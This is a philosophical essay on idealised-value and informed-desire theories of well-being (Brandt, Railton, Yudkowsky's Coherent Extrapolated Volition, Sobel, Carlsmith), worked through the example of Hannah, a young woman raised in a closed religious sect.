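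Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it chooses from what his past behaviour shows he likes, he will probably enjoy its suggestions but may never come across anything that would change him. The developers could make it occasionally suggest something quite unlike his usual choices, as a friend might drag him to a concert. This seems acceptable by Ammann's test if George knows about it and can turn it off. But if the developers also trained the assistant on how much George enjoyed each suggestion that week, it would soon stop making the unusual ones, because he may not enjoy them at first, just as Daniel fell asleep the first time he went to hear jazz.

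## Proposals to follow the values people would have after reflection

An assistant that expected George to come to love jazz could judge its suggestions by the tastes he would have after a few months of listening, even if the first concert bored him. The same idea might help with values that come from bad influences. We could try to satisfy a person's idealised values rather than her current ones. Her idealised values are those she would have after some specified improvement in her knowledge, reasoning or reflection. Carroll and colleagues would call this a privileged reward, since somebody has to choose the improvement.

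Suppose Hannah, 24, grew up in a closed religious sect. The elders taught her that God speaks through them, that hospitals harm the soul, and that people who leave are miserable. She values obedience for its own sake and wants to marry the man they choose for her. In fact, the founder copied his revelations from a novel, and most of the people who left are doing well. If Hannah knew this and had a few years to think about it, she would still love the singing and the shared meals, but would no longer care about obeying the elders and would want to train as a nurse.

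An official who applied a current-values standard would help Hannah marry and keep her away from hospitals. One who relied on his own idea of a good life might send her to nursing college because he approves of nurses. Idealised values seem better than either, because they differ from what the elders taught her but are still values she would hold herself.

### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a thing is good if it is rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that the patient repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every fact that might affect her desires, using logic, current science and publicly available evidence. Nobody may sway her with prestige, rewards or loaded language. In this therapy, Hannah might picture the founder at his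 desk with the novel open in front of him whenever she felt the urge to obey.

By Brandt's definition, the urge was irrational if it faded. But years of reward and punishment might have fixed it so firmly that no information could weaken it. It would then count as rational, although it survived only because the elders had trained her so well.

Another difficulty is that a fully informed person does not always want what an uninformed person needs. The pseudonymous crazy88, co-author of an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the time would be good for her, but her fully informed self already knows it and would not want to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 proposal avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want, if she considered her actual situation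 with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning. Hannah's adviser would know how to open a bank account, and would want Hannah to learn. The adviser might also want her to stay in the sect until she had somewhere else to live.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. He wanted a goal for a superintelligent AI, and did not think its programmers were entitled to choose everyone's morals. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder example, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow, and if he did outgrow it, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concluded that helping Fred does not include helping him kill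 Steve.

The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about.

The part of the proposal about who people wish they were could go wrong for Hannah. The elders taught her to be ashamed of her doubts, so she wishes she had none. An AI that granted this wish before telling her about the founder might make her more obedient.

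Yudkowsky also distinguished extrapolations by their "distance", or how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance result, need a long education before accepting a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Hannah's wish to be a nurse is probably at a medium distance. Yudkowsky thought people who help their friends should keep to short distances, because they predict badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By this rule, a cousin who had left the sect could argue with Hannah but not overrule her. Yudkowsky thought an AI would need different precautions, and was willing to let it extrapolate to longer distances.

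He was never very attached to the details. He revised the proposal within two days and wrote that he might scrap it the following year. He also meant it only as a starting point, since the AI would work out what system people's extrapolated wishes favoured and could replace itself with that. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described combining all the stable outlooks that humanity might reach on reflection and acting on whatever had the most coherent support among them. Replying to crazy88's essay, he said that such theories were attractive because a computer could in principle carry out or approximate them, but that getting consistent values out of a messy human mind was not trivial. LessWrong's reference page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents the proposal as an argument that programming an AI with what we think we want would not be enough.

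### Comparing lives from the inside

Railton's adviser has to know what each of Hannah's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this requirement makes such theories unworkable. He thought that a person has to experience some lives to evaluate them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. One of Hannah's possible lives is a life of untroubled faith, and an adviser who knows where the revelations came from cannot experience it.

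Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But a sceptic who suddenly remembers forty years of faith may not appreciate what those years were like at the time. Recovering so many lives at once might also drive the adviser mad.

Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she pointed out that a person can choose between two flavours of ice cream without changing her tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness suit different kinds of people. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. A theory could also require less knowledge, such as only what the person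 is capable of knowing.

Crazy88 suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of Hannah who had developed along different paths, and they would vote and trade with one another. Each would need to live only one life, but she might misjudge the lives she had not lived. And if most paths led to madness, choosing members at random would produce a mad parliament.

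In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern says that Sobel's argument depends on requiring the adviser never to make a mistake. Without that requirement, an adviser can judge with incomplete information, as people do every day. Gwern also describes a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without experiencing it. Paul's argument about parenthood counts against this, but a rough estimate may still be possible, as it was for Sally.

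How much these objections matter depends on the adviser's role in the theory. If her verdict is what makes one life better than another, she needs a verdict on every pair of lives, or the theory has to accept that some lives are incomparable. If she only helps us find out what would be good for Hannah, she can be useful even if she is imperfect. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theory of well-being available, despite his earlier criticism.

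### Information that changes the person

Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a far better existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might dread living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky answered that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser who compared Hannah's life with the adviser's own would see it as a terrible loss. He proposed that the adviser value the outcomes themselves, so that any improvement in Hannah's life would count as a gain.

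It is harder to know what to do when information changes someone's values without any obvious error. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. If she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes, but now she considers it brainwashing. Full information seems to include the novel, and she cannot decide whether to read it just from knowing how she would react.

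Yudkowsky similarly says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He wants it to judge that future by the concern he has now for his later selves. This gives the right answer about heroin. But Hannah thinks of life outside the sect much as Yudkowsky thinks of addiction, so if her present values are the standard for everything she might become, she will never leave.

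Full information might also require a mind quite unlike a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and cannot explain why. The actual Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies, and he cannot tell whether the larger mind has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Yudkowsky would give such distant selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. Suppose they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the proposal more conservative, because many good changes would also look incomprehensible in advance.

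### Why the idealised self should count

Even if we knew what an idealised Hannah would want, the actual Hannah could ask why that should matter to her. Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that she may not care what her idealised self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

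In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to another part of Rosati's argument by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates her. If Hannah admires people who face the truth, an adviser who has faced it is closer to someone she wants to be, although Hannah also admires people who never doubt.

David Enoch made a different objection in 2005. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, he sees no reason to improve them first. We check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for it to show, and checking them would be pointless if the time were whatever the watch showed. Similarly, someone who wants to improve a person's desires seems to assume that there is already a right answer, which better desires would match more closely.

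Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that the facts to get right are about what the options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might vary the order of the flavours and have her rinse her mouth between them, and can do this without already knowing the answer. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. Advice about unfamiliar options also need not feel alien, since people happily ask locals which restaurants would suit them. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

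Sobel's answer works well if Hannah wants to obey the elders because she thinks they speak for God. In that case she wants to obey God, and obeying the elders would not achieve that. The answer works less well if she has come to value obedience to the elders for its own sake. She might then picture her life in the sect accurately, including the forged revelations, and still want it.

### The same two books in opposite orders

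The tester can vary the order of the flavours because tasting one usually doesn't change a person's preferences, but reading a book may. Suppose that Hannah has left the sect and wants to decide how much she values independence compared with loyalty to a community. On a scale from 0 (she cares only about loyalty) to 10 (she cares only about independence), she starts at 5. One book argues for 1 and another for 9, and both are accurate and well reasoned.

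Hannah judges arguments partly by what she already thinks. If a book's position is within 5 points of hers, she moves halfway toward it. If it is further away, she finds it unconvincing and does not move.

| Order | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, then independence | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Independence, then loyalty | 5 | 7 | 7 |

If Hannah reads the book on loyalty first, she ends up 6 points away from the book on independence, so it fails to persuade her. The reverse happens if she starts with the book on independence. Rereading both books widens the gap between the two outcomes, because only the book she read first still persuades her, and she gradually approaches 1 in one case and 9 in the other. In both cases, she can sincerely say that she considered the other side. "What Hannah would value after reading both books" therefore does not refer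 to a single set of values.

An AI could simulate both orders, but would end up with two Hannahs who could not persuade each other, much like Cohen's twins. The average of their positions is 5, which neither accepts. If they voted, the result would depend on how many copies of Hannah the designers assigned to each order.

In this example, the order matters only if Hannah starts between 4 and 6. If she started at 3, she would find the book on independence unconvincing whenever she read it, and would approach 1 in either order. Reflection would then have a single endpoint, but that would not make it trustworthy. If she started at 3 because of the elders' training, that training would also be largely responsible for where she ended up.

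### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith thinks there are many ways to idealise a person, and that choosing among them already requires values. Even with full information, she would still have to decide how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, and whether to trust her judgment when she is calm or when she is moved. In physics, we could defend a preference for simple theories by showing that they tend to be true. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, as on Street's constructivism, there is no independent truth about value against which to test a method of idealising.

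If we let people choose the method themselves, Hannah would today choose to pray and consult the elders. A person can also have conflicting views about how to think, and people sometimes change their method because they dislike where it leads. Someone whose preferred way of reasoning implied that she should abandon her friends might reasonably doubt the reasoning, but if her current choice of method were final, she could never be wrong about it.

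Using the method Hannah would choose after idealisation does not help either, because we would already need a method of idealising her to find out which one she would choose. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote under the best voting system. A method can also win approval too easily from the person it produces, since even indoctrination can do that. We could add more checks, such as having ten copies of Hannah think about each step for a thousand years, but then someone could ask why we did not use a hundred.

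Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can advise a person but cannot decide for her. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the process that led to it. He has no worked-out account of how such a choice could be more than arbitrary, but he is moderately optimistic that there is one.

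He seems right that a prediction about what Hannah would want does not oblige her to want it. But this leaves the decision to Hannah, who was raised by the elders and told by them which advisers to ignore. She could still decide gradually, by meeting one person who has left, seeing whether that person is as miserable as the elders claim, and then deciding whether to meet another. As with Callard's aspirants, each step could give her a better basis for the next.

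### Where the methods agree

Carlsmith also considers a reply that saves part of the original idea. Different ways of reflecting may lead to different conclusions on many questions but the same conclusion on some. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to eat bricks or torture cats, so he would be making a mistake if he devoted his life to either. In the example of the two books, if both authors opposed letting sick children die untreated, Hannah might come to oppose it whichever book she read first.

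Hannah's cousin could use this kind of agreement without knowing exactly what Hannah would end up valuing. Most reasonable ways of informing her would probably lead her to want a doctor for a child with a dangerous fever. They might lead her to different conclusions about leaving the sect, so the cousin would have a weaker case for pressing her to go.

Some people think that anyone unsure whether different methods of reflection agree should act as if they do. If the methods agree, she gains by following them, and if they don't, no answer was better than another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this argument holds only for people whose values are unsettled. A person with firm convictions could lose something she cares about by deferring to a method that turns out to be arbitrary.

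A more modest approach is to correct less. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed kind against five objections, including that reconstructing people's preferences is not feasible. Correcting only Hannah's factual beliefs would avoid many of the choices that trouble Carlsmith, such as how empathetic or consistent to make her. But it would also leave in place any value the elders had instilled without using a false belief.

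Even partial agreement between methods of reflection depends on which ones we include. If prayer with the elders counts, the methods may not agree even about the doctor. The cousin needs a reason to leave it out, and Hannah would not accept "I wouldn't use it." A better reason is that the elders forbid her to check what they tell her. Hannah trusts the elders because she believes they tell her the truth, so she already has some reason to care whether they do.
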